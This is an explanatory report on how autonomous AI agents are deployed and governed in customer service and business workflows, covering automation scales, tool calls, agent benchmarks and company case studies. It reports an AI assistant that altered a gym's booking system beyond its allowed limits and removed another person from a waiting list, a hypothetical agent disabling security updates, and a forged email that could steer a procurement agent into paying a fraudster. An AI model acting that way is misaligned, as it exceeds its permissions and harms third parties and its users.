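# Governance of autonomous AI agents in customer service, business workflows and critical infrastructure

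## Decision support, fixed-rule automation and AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools or controls. Retailers and banks use agents to answer customers' questions and change their orders or accounts. Other companies use them to process purchases, claims and invoices, and some energy and telecommunications operators let AI adjust parts of their networks. An action is autonomous if it takes effect without a person specifically approving it. Governing such actions means deciding what the system may do, who monitors it, what records it keeps and who is responsible for the damage when it goes wrong.

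Customer service, business workflows and critical infrastructure all used software long before AI agents, mostly in two forms. A decision-support tool provides information or recommendations and leaves the decision and the action to a person. Fixed-rule automation acts without a person but follows conditions and responses that someone wrote in advance. Agents share features with both, and the distinction between manual and automatic work is too coarse to show which ones.

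### Four stages of automation

Human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, offers a finer scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A car's navigation system, for instance, fully automates the first two stages by gathering traffic reports and calculating routes, partly automates the third by recommending a route, and leaves the fourth, the driving, to the driver. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They thought the choice important because automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

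An older scale, which Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, ranked automation along a single dimension with ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that decides, acts and ignores the person. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person agrees, which is human approval, or "human in the loop". At the sixth, it goes ahead unless a person stops it in time, which is close to human supervision, or "human on the loop". A single scale cannot show which parts of a task the software performs. It also implies that every gain in automation takes some control away from a person. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some surprise, that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

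### The earlier tools

*Chatbots in consumer finance*, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2023, describes scripted chatbots, which follow a decision tree or look for keywords in what the customer types, then return a preset reply. A bank's chatbot might offer a short menu with "check my balance" and "make a payment" on it, but it can't help a customer whose problem is not on the menu.

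Call centres have long used the word "agent" for the employee who answers, so an "agent-assist" screen helps a person. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) examines one that Alibaba developed in 2023 for its Taobao marketplace. Language models suggest text during the chat, including a diagnosis of what has gone wrong with the customer's order. The suggestions are visible only to the employee, who can send one with a click, edit it first, or ignore it and type something else.

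Offices use robotic process automation, software that repeats a clerk's keystrokes, for example to copy figures from a supplier's invoice into the accounts. They also use approval queues, in which software collects a request, routes it to the right manager and executes it once the manager approves it. Both need someone to define the process in advance. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) describes traditional process software in which people model the sequence of steps, the decision points and the assignments before anything runs.

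The traditional software in a grid control room provides analysis, and operators decide how to act on it. Because sensor data are incomplete and sometimes wrong, a state estimation program calculates the most likely voltages and power flows across the whole network. Contingency analysis starts from that estimate and simulates the loss of one line, transformer or generator at a time to find which single failures would overload the remaining equipment. Other devices on the grid act automatically, such as protective relays, which open a circuit breaker when the current exceeds a set limit.

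| Tool | Gathers information | Analyses it | Selects the action | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted chatbot | Software, from menus or keywords | Software matches input to a branch | Rule written in advance | Software |
| Agent-assist screen | Software and employee | Model drafts a diagnosis | Employee, from suggestions | Employee |
| Robotic process automation | Software | Little or none | Rule written in advance | Software |
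| Approval queue | Software | Software sorts by rule; manager reads | Manager | Software, after sign-off |
| State estimation and contingency analysis | Software, from sensors | Software | Operator | Operator, through the control system |
| Protective relay | Device | Device compares reading with limit | Rule written in advance | Device |
| AI agent | Model, through tools | Model | Model | Software, at the model's request |

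The key difference between the rows of the table is how the action is selected. In every row except the last, either a person selects it or a rule written by a person determines it. Many of the earlier tools carried out actions, and several did sophisticated analysis, but they relied on a person or a written rule to decide what action should follow from the analysis.

### One request, step by step

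A small case shows how an agent fills that column. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), a paper on testing such systems, includes a simulated customer who has an order pending at an online shop and is about to move to a different city. The customer wants the delivery address changed to the new home, confirmation of the change, and the new total price. Suppose the agent works under the retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for service agents. The policy's rules read much like instructions to a new employee.

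The agent starts with a standing goal from the shop, to help customers with their orders within the policy, and a particular goal from the customer's message. Before the model produces anything, the software around it assembles the context, which is the text the model will work from. It contains the policy, a description of each available tool, and the conversation so far. It doesn't yet include the order, so the model has only the customer's word that the order exists.

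The model then chooses its first action. It can reply, ask a question, call a tool, or hand the case to a person (escalation). The policy requires it to establish who the customer is before discussing an order, even if the customer has already given a user ID, so a sound choice is to ask for identifying details and look them up. Once it has identified the customer, the model requests the order record.

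This request is the tool call. The model writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to use, such as an order number. The surrounding software reads that text and runs the matching function if the agent has permission, meaning the technical right to use that tool or data. The model does not access the database directly. The software adds the result to the context as text, such as an order record with the status "pending" and the old address.

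The model then chooses its next step based on the order record. The policy allows changes to pending orders, but the agent must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes" before any action that updates the database. The model therefore writes out the new address and asks the customer to confirm it. When the customer agrees, the model calls the tool that changes the address, receives the updated order from the database, and reports the change and the price. If the record had shown that the parcel was already on its way, the same cycle would have led to a different outcome, perhaps a refusal with an explanation. The policy permits a transfer to a person only when the request is beyond what the agent can do.

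In this example, the customer approves the change, but can only confirm that the address is correct, not that the change follows the shop's rules. No employee approves it, so the action is autonomous from the shop's point of view.

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same cycle as a loop directed by the agent, which makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan, repeating until it has finished or has to ask a person. In its example, a company's system flags a hotel charge on an expense claim for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap figure, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. Anthropic separates four components in such a system: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment in which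 the agent runs, which determines the files and systems it can reach. Behaviour depends on all four, so the shop in the address example could turn its agent into a decision-support tool by removing the one tool that writes to the database, without changing the model.

### Setting a goal and choosing the means

The customer and the shop decided what should happen, and the model decided how. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the first goal autonomy, which only the human user has, and the second solution autonomy, which the user grants to the system. (Their "user" is the bank or retailer that deploys the agent, usually called the deployer. They reserve "deployer" for a firm between the developer and the user that adapts the developer's model.) Under fixed-rule automation, the organisation keeps both. The shop decides that addresses may be changed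 and also specifies the screens, checks and database updates for changing them.

Letting an agent choose how to reach a goal is risky because goals are nearly always incomplete. 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom lists work on "underspecified objectives" among the features that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems. In one example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart. This would meet the goal but leave the owner worse off. A person would probably have known not to do this without being told, and a written procedure would not have included the step.

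Machines acted alone long before AI agents existed. Relays have cut off faulty lines for about a century, faster than any operator could, and banks' systems pay standing orders overnight without a clerk looking at them. Automation that chooses how to do a task is not wholly new either. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which classifies how automation reaches different kinds of work, draws its most important boundary between automation that executes a predefined procedure and automation that selects, updates or optimises the procedure, route or schedule. Route planners and the programs that work out which power stations should run have done the latter for decades. Even learned models have long acted by themselves, for example when a bank's fraud system declines a card.

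In all of these cases, though, engineers fixed the range of possible actions beforehand. A relay either trips or does not. A fraud model produces a score, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. A program that schedules power stations may search an enormous number of combinations, but its builders chose the variables and wrote the costs and limits as equations. In principle, someone could examine the design of such a system and determine what it could do next.

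An agent that runs on a language model also has a finite list of tools, but nobody has listed the situations in which it will use them or the order in which it will combine them. In the same conversation, the customer who is moving house asks about an older order. If the agent cannot guarantee that the shop will process it within five days, the customer wants to cancel it and know the refund amount. A scripted chatbot has no branch for this conditional cancellation unless somebody anticipated it. The agent has to work out that it cannot guarantee a date and should therefore cancel the order. It may do so, or it may promise the five days, since the policy forbids made-up information but does not physically prevent it.

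AI agents are new in that a learned model chooses what to do in situations nobody specified. Fixed-rule systems also encounter situations their designers did not foresee, and sometimes respond badly, but somebody wrote down the response in advance. Reed and colleagues doubt that comparing agents with employees, who improvise all the time, is very reassuring. An agent does not reason as a person does, may confuse correlation with cause, and may explain a decision inaccurately. They also argue that much existing regulation assumes a human controls the process.

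### Three tests for a product called autonomous

Whether a product is autonomous is a separate question, and researchers use the word differently. In *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, agents are autonomous almost by definition, because they take the initiative to pursue a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the criteria in use, points out that agents were not historically required to pursue goals independently, and that most AI agents today are not fully autonomous. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can fall well short of full autonomy, with people setting its goals and limits, and still change a thousand addresses a day that no employee looks at.

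*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's remaining role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches. It treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from capability. For governance, this is the most useful of the three positions. A company can put a very strong model behind an approval button or give a mediocre one write access to the billing system, and a buyer can't tell which from the product's label or the model's quality. Three questions work better, and they are best asked about each kind of action separately, since most products combine several kinds.

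**Does it act or propose?** Alibaba's assistant proposes, because nothing it drafts reaches the customer until an employee sends it. The shop's agent proposes the new address to the customer and then updates the shop's database. A vendor's statement that its system "resolves" requests doesn't settle the question, since an employee may still take the final step. The answer often depends on the settings. In Anthropic's products, a user can choose to always allow, require approval for or block each action. The user can, for example, let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. An agent that only proposes can still cause harm, because people who approve suggestions all day may stop reading them, but a person at least has the chance to refuse.

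**Who can stop it?** Stopping a system takes the power to intervene, a view of what it is doing, and enough time. The customer can stop the address change by saying no. The shop's staff can stop it only if they are watching the conversation live or have withdrawn the tool beforehand. With a relay, withdrawing it beforehand is the only option. In their guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend points of human control throughout an agent's work, including live monitoring with the ability to interrupt and mandatory approval at decision steps. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should determine when it needs approval, so a system that decides for itself when to consult a person does not meet their recommendations.

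Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls, the single actions that its customers' agents requested through its public interface. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". That phrase can cover both a person who approves the action and a person who merely takes part in the conversation, so the figure does not show how often someone could stop the action. Anthropic also could not see any review that its customers carry out downstream, so the true share with human involvement may be higher.

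**Can the action be undone?** The shop can reverse a change of address in seconds until the parcel leaves the warehouse. After that, it can still correct the database entry just as easily, but the goods are already on their way to the wrong city. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on timing and on what happens outside the software. An email to a customer can't be undone once it is sent. The same guidance recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that people approve high-impact actions in advance.

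In the sample of tool calls, 0.8 per cent of actions, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. The figure is a weak guide to customer service or power supply. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where undoing an edit is routine, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few per cent. Anthropic also had to judge each call in isolation. A call that changes an address looks reversible on its own, but whether a mistaken change can be reversed depends on how soon somebody notices it.

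## Agents that settle customer requests

The online shop's agent could change a delivery address because the shop had given it a tool that writes to the order database. Some deployed customer service agents have such tools, while others can only look up information and answer questions. Companies' announcements often don't make clear which kind of agent they are describing.

### What deployed agents do

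Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models in February 2024. In its announcement, Klarna said the assistant handled matters including refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes. The investment research firm Sacra reports in *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. In November 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025).

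None of these figures counts refunds paid or purchases cancelled. They do not show how often the assistant changed an account itself and how often it told the customer what to do. The comparison with employees is also less exact than it appears. Klarna had already claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 employees in its first month, when it handled 2.3 million conversations. That is about 3,300 conversations per employee, or some 150 per working day. Either Klarna assumed that an employee runs several chats at once, or many of the conversations were very short.

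Shoppers at two L'Oréal brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, can track orders and get answers from the cosmetics company's AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). A human adviser still decides whether a customer should have a discount code, then types a prompt for the software to issue it. Advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue each code.

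Verizon, the US telephone company, told Reuters in April 2025 that 28,000 of its customer service staff were using an assistant built on Google's Gemini models. The assistant suggests answers from internal documents while the employee talks to the caller, so it is a decision-support tool like Alibaba's.

An agent that only answers questions can still cause harm. A New York City chatbot gave business owners advice that would have led them to break the law, and Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. In both cases a person had to act on the wrong answer before it caused harm, whereas an agent with write access can act on its own mistake immediately.

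### How companies count a resolved request

Salesforce sells customer service agents under the name Agentforce and runs one on its own help site, where it mostly answers questions about Salesforce's software. In February 2025 the company reported that this agent had handled 380,000 conversations, resolved 84 per cent and passed 2 per cent to a person. The other 14 per cent, about 53,000 conversations, were apparently neither resolved nor escalated, and presumably many of those customers left. In September 2025 chief executive Marc Benioff said Salesforce had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

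Vendors differ in what they count as a resolved request. Intercom charges clients for each conversation that its support agent, Fin, resolves. According to its 2025 documentation, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after the agent's last answer without asking for more help. The second condition covers customers who got what they wanted without saying so, but also those who gave up, phoned instead, or left satisfied with a wrong answer.

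Repeat contacts are better evidence, because a customer whose problem persists will often come back. A Klarna spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive in May 2025 that repeat issues had fallen by 25 per cent since the assistant's launch. But this measure misses customers who don't return, and it depends on how long the company tracks customers after the first contact and whether it links a chat in May to a phone call in June.

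For an agent that changes accounts, a company could use a firmer measure, the number of requests that left the account in the correct state. This requires someone who knows what the correct state was. Researchers can arrange that in a simulation, where they can also see how an agent comes to issue a refund.

### A refund, from identity check to payment

In 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, another company that sells customer service agents, published *τ-bench*, the test that *τ²-Bench* later extended. In one τ-bench task, a simulated shopper called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

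As with the address change, the agent first has to identify the customer, here by email address or by name and postcode. The order has already arrived, and the shop's policy allows only one return or exchange for each delivered order, so the customer can't have both. The agent has to apply that rule, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, report both figures and propose the return. Once the customer agrees, the agent calls the return function with the order number, the item and a payment card.

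| Step | What the model does, following the written policy | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Asks for details before discussing the order | Matches them to a customer record |
| Read the order | Requests the record | Supplies items, prices and status |
| Decide what the customer may have | Applies the one-return-or-exchange rule and compares the savings | Rejects an exchange if the order has not arrived or an item does not exist |
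| Get the customer's consent | Lists the details and waits for a "yes" | Nothing |
| Choose where the money goes | Names a payment method | Rejects a method that is not on the customer's profile |
| Record the return | Calls the return function | Changes the order's status to "return requested" |
| Pay | Nothing | Sends the money, in a real shop usually after the goods come back |

A rule in the right-hand column holds whatever anyone types, even if a customer tries to manipulate the agent, while a rule in the middle column holds only when the model follows it. The consent rule is entirely in the middle column, so the system would still accept a return if the agent didn't ask for consent. In the airline version of the test, the free baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership level and cabin, but the model fills in how many bags the passenger must pay for, and the booking function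 accepts whatever number the model enters. Yao and colleagues compare this to the freedom that airlines give their human staff.

The sequence of an agent's actions can matter as much as the rules. In one 2024 trial, a customer wanted to exchange two items from the same order. The agent passed every individual check in the code, but it exchanged the first item separately. This used up the order's only exchange, so the second item could no longer be swapped.

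Yao and colleagues also tried deleting the written policy from the model's instructions. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model they tested, fell only from 61 to 57 per cent on the retail tasks, but from 33 to 11 per cent on the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary. Its retail success had apparently come mostly from common sense. An agent that works this way will make mistakes wherever a shop's rules differ from what seems natural. A company can move such rules into code, for example by having a function calculate the baggage fee, but it then has to foresee the cases and maintain the function, as fixed-rule automation always required.

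### Testing agents on simulated customers

In the test, a second language model plays the customer, with private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The original retail version has 115 tasks and a shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. There are also 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct one and checks whether the agent's replies included any figures the customer needed. The wording of the conversation can therefore vary, and nobody has to judge whether the agent was helpful.

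This check misses some failures. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass. When the agent should refuse a request, the database should not change, so an agent that does nothing leaves it in the correct state.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of retail tasks and 35 per cent of airline tasks at the first attempt, but these scores are now out of date. In just over half of the 36 failures that the team examined by hand, the agent put wrong details in a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in the rest it only partly completed a request with several parts.

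*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 87 per cent of airline tasks, 81 per cent of retail tasks, and 85 per cent of tasks in a telecommunications version, where the agent helps a customer fix a mobile phone. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that any company can download and run, completed 87, 89 and 98 per cent respectively. Other teams have revised the tasks since 2024, so the comparison with earlier results is rough, but the improvement is far too large for the revisions to explain.

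Mistakes in the test now account for a noticeable part of the remaining failures. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a public results page, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. In the later version, Yano and colleagues still found about 10 per cent of the airline and retail tasks invalid. Some had no solution, and in others the agent had to guess which of several cards the customer meant.

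They also found a scoring error similar to the problem with counting resolutions. The test software treated an agent's empty replies as technical faults and, if they persisted, left those conversations out of the average. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93 per cent on the airline tasks under that rule, but 29 per cent when the excluded conversations were counted as failures.

Banking requests are harder to settle. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated bank with 698 internal documents, which they have to search to find the rules and even some of their own tools. The average task needs about 19 documents and nine to ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the transaction history mean that the agent should cancel it. In March 2026 the best score was 25.5 per cent. Giving the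 models the right documents raised the best score only to about 40 per cent, so search was only part of the difficulty, and the models were also misapplying rules they had been given.

At the start of December 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 per cent, and two other models were within a point of it. The best score had doubled in nine months. Gains in general capability don't always raise the score, though. Artificial Analysis reported in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI's new flagship model scored two or three points lower on the banking tasks than its predecessor.

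### Succeeding on every try

An average hides whether an agent treats the same request the same way each time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If a task is run n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks. C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts from the successful ones, and C(n, k) the number of ways to pick k from all of them. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance on every try and the tries are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 per cent.

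Two agents with the same average can differ widely on this measure. Suppose one agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90 per cent, but the first has a pass^8 of 43 per cent and the second 90 per cent. In 2024 GPT-4o scored just under 25 per cent on retail tasks when it had to succeed on all eight tries. If its 61 per cent chance of success on a single try had applied equally to every task, it would have scored 2 per cent. So it nearly always got some tasks right, but on many others the result was partly luck. The banking results show a similar pattern, with 25.5 per cent on one try and at most 13.4 per cent on all four.

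A customer usually asks only once, so a customer of a 90 per cent agent has a 90 per cent chance of correct treatment, not 43 per cent. Either of the two imaginary agents would get 1,000 out of 10,000 refunds wrong, but what the company can do about it depends on the pattern of failures. If the failures are all of one type, the company can find that type in testing and send those requests to staff. If they are scattered, a successful test is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the next attempt, and two customers with identical claims can get different answers.

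Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They also test whether an agent can handle a reworded request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and whether its stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. An agent needs that last property to escalate the right cases. Across 15 models and two sets of tasks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

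A higher average success rate does eventually make an agent more consistent, because an agent that succeeds 98 per cent of the time on every task will succeed eight times in a row in 85 per cent of cases. Some models are already at that level on the telecommunications tasks, but none is close to it in the simulated bank.

### Companies that brought staff back

Klarna stopped hiring when it introduced its assistant in 2024 and, according to Customer Experience Dive, laid off workers. In May 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, on flexible terms that Siemiatkowski compared to Uber's. He said customers should always be able to speak to a human, and told Bloomberg that month that Klarna had given cost too much weight when organising the work, which had lowered quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained of generic answers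 and of an assistant that could not handle complicated questions.

In its financial reports, however, Klarna recorded no drop in customer satisfaction after the launch, and later said that customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. Both accounts may be accurate. If most questions are simple, the average satisfaction score can stay level while the minority of customers with difficult problems fare much worse.

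The return to human staff was also partial. The assistant was still handling two thirds of inquiries in May 2025, and its estimated share of the work grew afterwards. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, spending on customer service and operations fell by about a tenth per active user. Total spending rose from $42 million to $50 million despite the claimed savings, but the number of active users grew by 32 per cent.

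Company-wide headcount is a limited measure of the assistant's effect. Klarna (2026) reported in February that its headcount had fallen by 49 per cent since 2022 while revenue had doubled, but that period starts more than a year before the assistant existed, and the count covers the whole company. Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski expects the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about a fifth of employees leave each year.

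Commonwealth Bank of Australia fully reversed a smaller cut. In July 2025 it announced that it would eliminate 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised, saying that its initial assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business considerations and that the jobs were not redundant.

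The bank was wrong to infer from the number of calls its bot answered that it needed fewer employees. A bot can take 2,000 calls a week while total demand grows by more than that. The bank did not say that the bot had treated customers badly. Klarna's figure of 853 "full-time agents" depends on a similar conversion of calls into staff numbers, which is least reliable when software takes the short calls and leaves the long ones to employees.

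### Dead ends, refusals and unequal treatment

Customers could get stuck in automated service long before AI agents. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described bank customers caught in loops of unhelpful replies, unable to reach an employee. A fluent agent can make a dead end harder to recognise than a scripted chatbot's menu does, because it can keep offering something else to try. Under a transfer rule like the simulated shop's, whether the customer reaches a person depends on the agent's own assessment of what it can do. If the agent wrongly concludes that it has settled the request, the rule does not call for a transfer. Some rules now give customers a right to a human, but a company that reports, or pays for, requests resolved without one has a financial reason to make the transfer hard to find.

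Wrongful refusals are harder to detect than wrongful payments. When an agent wrongly pays a refund, the loss appears in the company's accounts, but when it wrongly refuses one, the order record does not change and the conversation may well count as resolved. In one airline task, for example, a passenger wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The agent should refuse the change and propose cancelling the booking and making a new one. An agent that only refuses would state the rule correctly but leave the passenger unaware of the alternative.

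Many customers won't complain about being refused a small sum, particularly if the refusal was polite and cited a policy, so complaint figures are a poor guide to how often an agent refuses wrongly. A company would learn more by having employees re-examine a random sample of refusals. Human staff also refuse people wrongly, but their mistakes vary, and a customer who calls back may get a better answer. When one model serves everyone, a misreading of the policy can affect every customer with the same problem.

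Agents can treat customers unequally as early as the identity check. When Yano and colleagues ran a machine-translated Japanese version of the tests, lookups failed because the database held customers' names in English while the customers wrote them in Japanese script. A small model also failed to recognise that Japanese names put the family name first. In their own, carefully localised version, scores still tended to be lower than in English on otherwise identical tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 95 per cent in English to 85 per cent in Japanese on airline tasks but did slightly better in Japanese on retail ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model of the kind that is cheap to run in volume, fell from 72 to 35 per cent on retail tasks. Part of the gap may come from the simulated customers, which followed their instructions less faithfully in Japanese.

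A customer's manner, like their language, may affect how well an agent serves them. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes an extension called τ-trait, which gives the simulated customers different personalities to test whether an agent serves them equally well. It has 218 tasks in retail, air travel, telecommunications and remote healthcare. The comparison is easier in simulation because an impatient customer and a patient one can have exactly the same order and rights, while no two customers in a company's real records match that closely.

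### The customer's own agent

Customers have begun to use their own agents. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a November press release, announced a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds products, buys them and handles returns. Such an assistant works for the customer, and the business may not know that it is dealing with software.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case from August 2026 in which a person asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse.

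The Australian Cyber Security Centre responded by warning of specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective through a shortcut its user did not intend. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve their actions, particularly those involving other people or outside services. It advised organisations that run online services to check their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate their users properly.

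Both halves of that advice apply here. The user wanted a place in a class and would probably have said no if the assistant had asked whether to remove someone else. The gym also had a limit on advance bookings that its system did not reliably enforce. Such a rule can work for years when people book through a website, because few of them will look for a way round it, but an agent looking for any route to a booking may find one in minutes.

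The person who lost a place on the waiting list had not chosen to use an agent and had no say in what it did. The shop's safeguard, which asks the customer for an explicit "yes", would not have helped either, because an assistant acting for the customer can also give the "yes".

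## Agents that carry out business workflows

Most business agents work out of customers' sight, on a company's purchase orders, invoices, software and personnel records. In customer service, a customer who gets too small a refund may complain, but a supplier whom the company has paid twice has less reason to, so the company has to find more of the mistakes itself.

### What the products can do without approval

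*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Thirteen are platforms that companies use to build agents for their own work. They include products from Microsoft; SAP, whose software many large companies use to keep their accounts; and ServiceNow, whose software many IT departments use to handle faults and requests.

The researchers graded the products on the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which runs from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Setting up a workflow agent is usually level 1 or 2, because an employee chooses the triggers, tools and limits. Once running, the agent often operates at levels 3 to 5. On six of the platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, an incoming email or a database change can start an agent, which then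 completes the task with no person involved.

A product's default settings can give the wrong impression of how much human oversight its agents have. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, requires approval for its Breeze agents' actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Breeze is also one of four products for which the researchers found no documented way to stop an agent mid-task. On some platforms, a company can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment.

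These grades show how far a company can remove approval. They don't measure how far companies have done so, because Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable version that a customer could readily configure, and a cautious company may run the same product at a much lower level. The researchers also relied on public documents without testing the agents, and they left out agents that companies build for internal use.

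Developers disclose little about safety. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each product, such as test results and known incidents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Two thirds of the entries for workflow platforms were missing. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), only four of the 13 most autonomous agents have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Workflow vendors more often publish security certificates, which help buyers worried about data leaks but don't show whether an agent pays the right supplier. Neither the vendor nor the customer can easily test the finished agent alone, because the vendor can't foresee everything its customers will build and the customer can't inspect the model.

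How much agents do varies by business function. The evidence is best for software maintenance and IT operations, since software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Some coding agents ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, though developers can often relax that setting. In personnel administration, an agent that manages a café in Stockholm advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Documented purchasing agents range from one that could not pay for anything itself to one with a company card. Vendors advertise invoicing agents but seldom publish how many payments go out without a clerk's approval.

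### Pilots and live use

Estimates of agent adoption vary widely, partly because surveys count different things. In mid-2025 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies and found that 62 per cent were at least experimenting with agents. Most of these were still only experimenting. McKinsey also found that 23 per cent were scaling up an agent somewhere in the company, and no more than 10 per cent in any single function, according to a collection of survey results by the agency Digital Applied (2026). The same collection cites a 2026 survey of chief information officers by the research firm Gartner, in which 17 per cent had deployed agents.

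The accounting firm KPMG reported much faster growth, with deployment rising from 11 per cent of organisations in the first quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the third (cited in Raji and Bashir, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, 2026). KPMG surveys large American companies, which probably explains part of the gap.

All of these surveys count companies, so a company with one agent answering questions about passwords counts as much as one whose agents pay its suppliers. The figures also don't separate agents that act alone from those that wait for approval. The lower figures are the better guide to live use, though only the Gartner survey is from 2026 and the share has probably risen since.

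There is also little public evidence about the quality of live deployments. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) scored 35 public deployments on a five-level scale of how well organisations govern their agents, and all 35 fell in the lowest band. They designed the scale themselves. They also relied on public sources, so a company that had good controls but never described them publicly would probably score badly too.

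### An invoice that the rules did not foresee

Suppose a company's accounts software pays an invoice automatically if the supplier, quantity and price match the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. An invoice then arrives from a supplier that has merged with another firm. The goods and price are correct, but the name and bank account are new.

Software that follows fixed rules puts the invoice in a queue because the name does not match. A clerk phones the supplier on the old number, confirms the merger and updates the record, so the payment may be a week late.

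An agent with the goal of processing invoices can search the company's email, find a message announcing a supplier's merger, change the bank details in the supplier's record, and pay. It may do this without any instructions on whether an email is sufficient evidence for changing an account number. If the message is genuine, the agent has saved a clerk half an hour. If it is forged, the money has gone to a fraudster, and later invoices with the same bank details will match the altered record. Changed bank details are a standard form of invoice fraud, and an outsider can write such a message specifically to manipulate a procurement agent.

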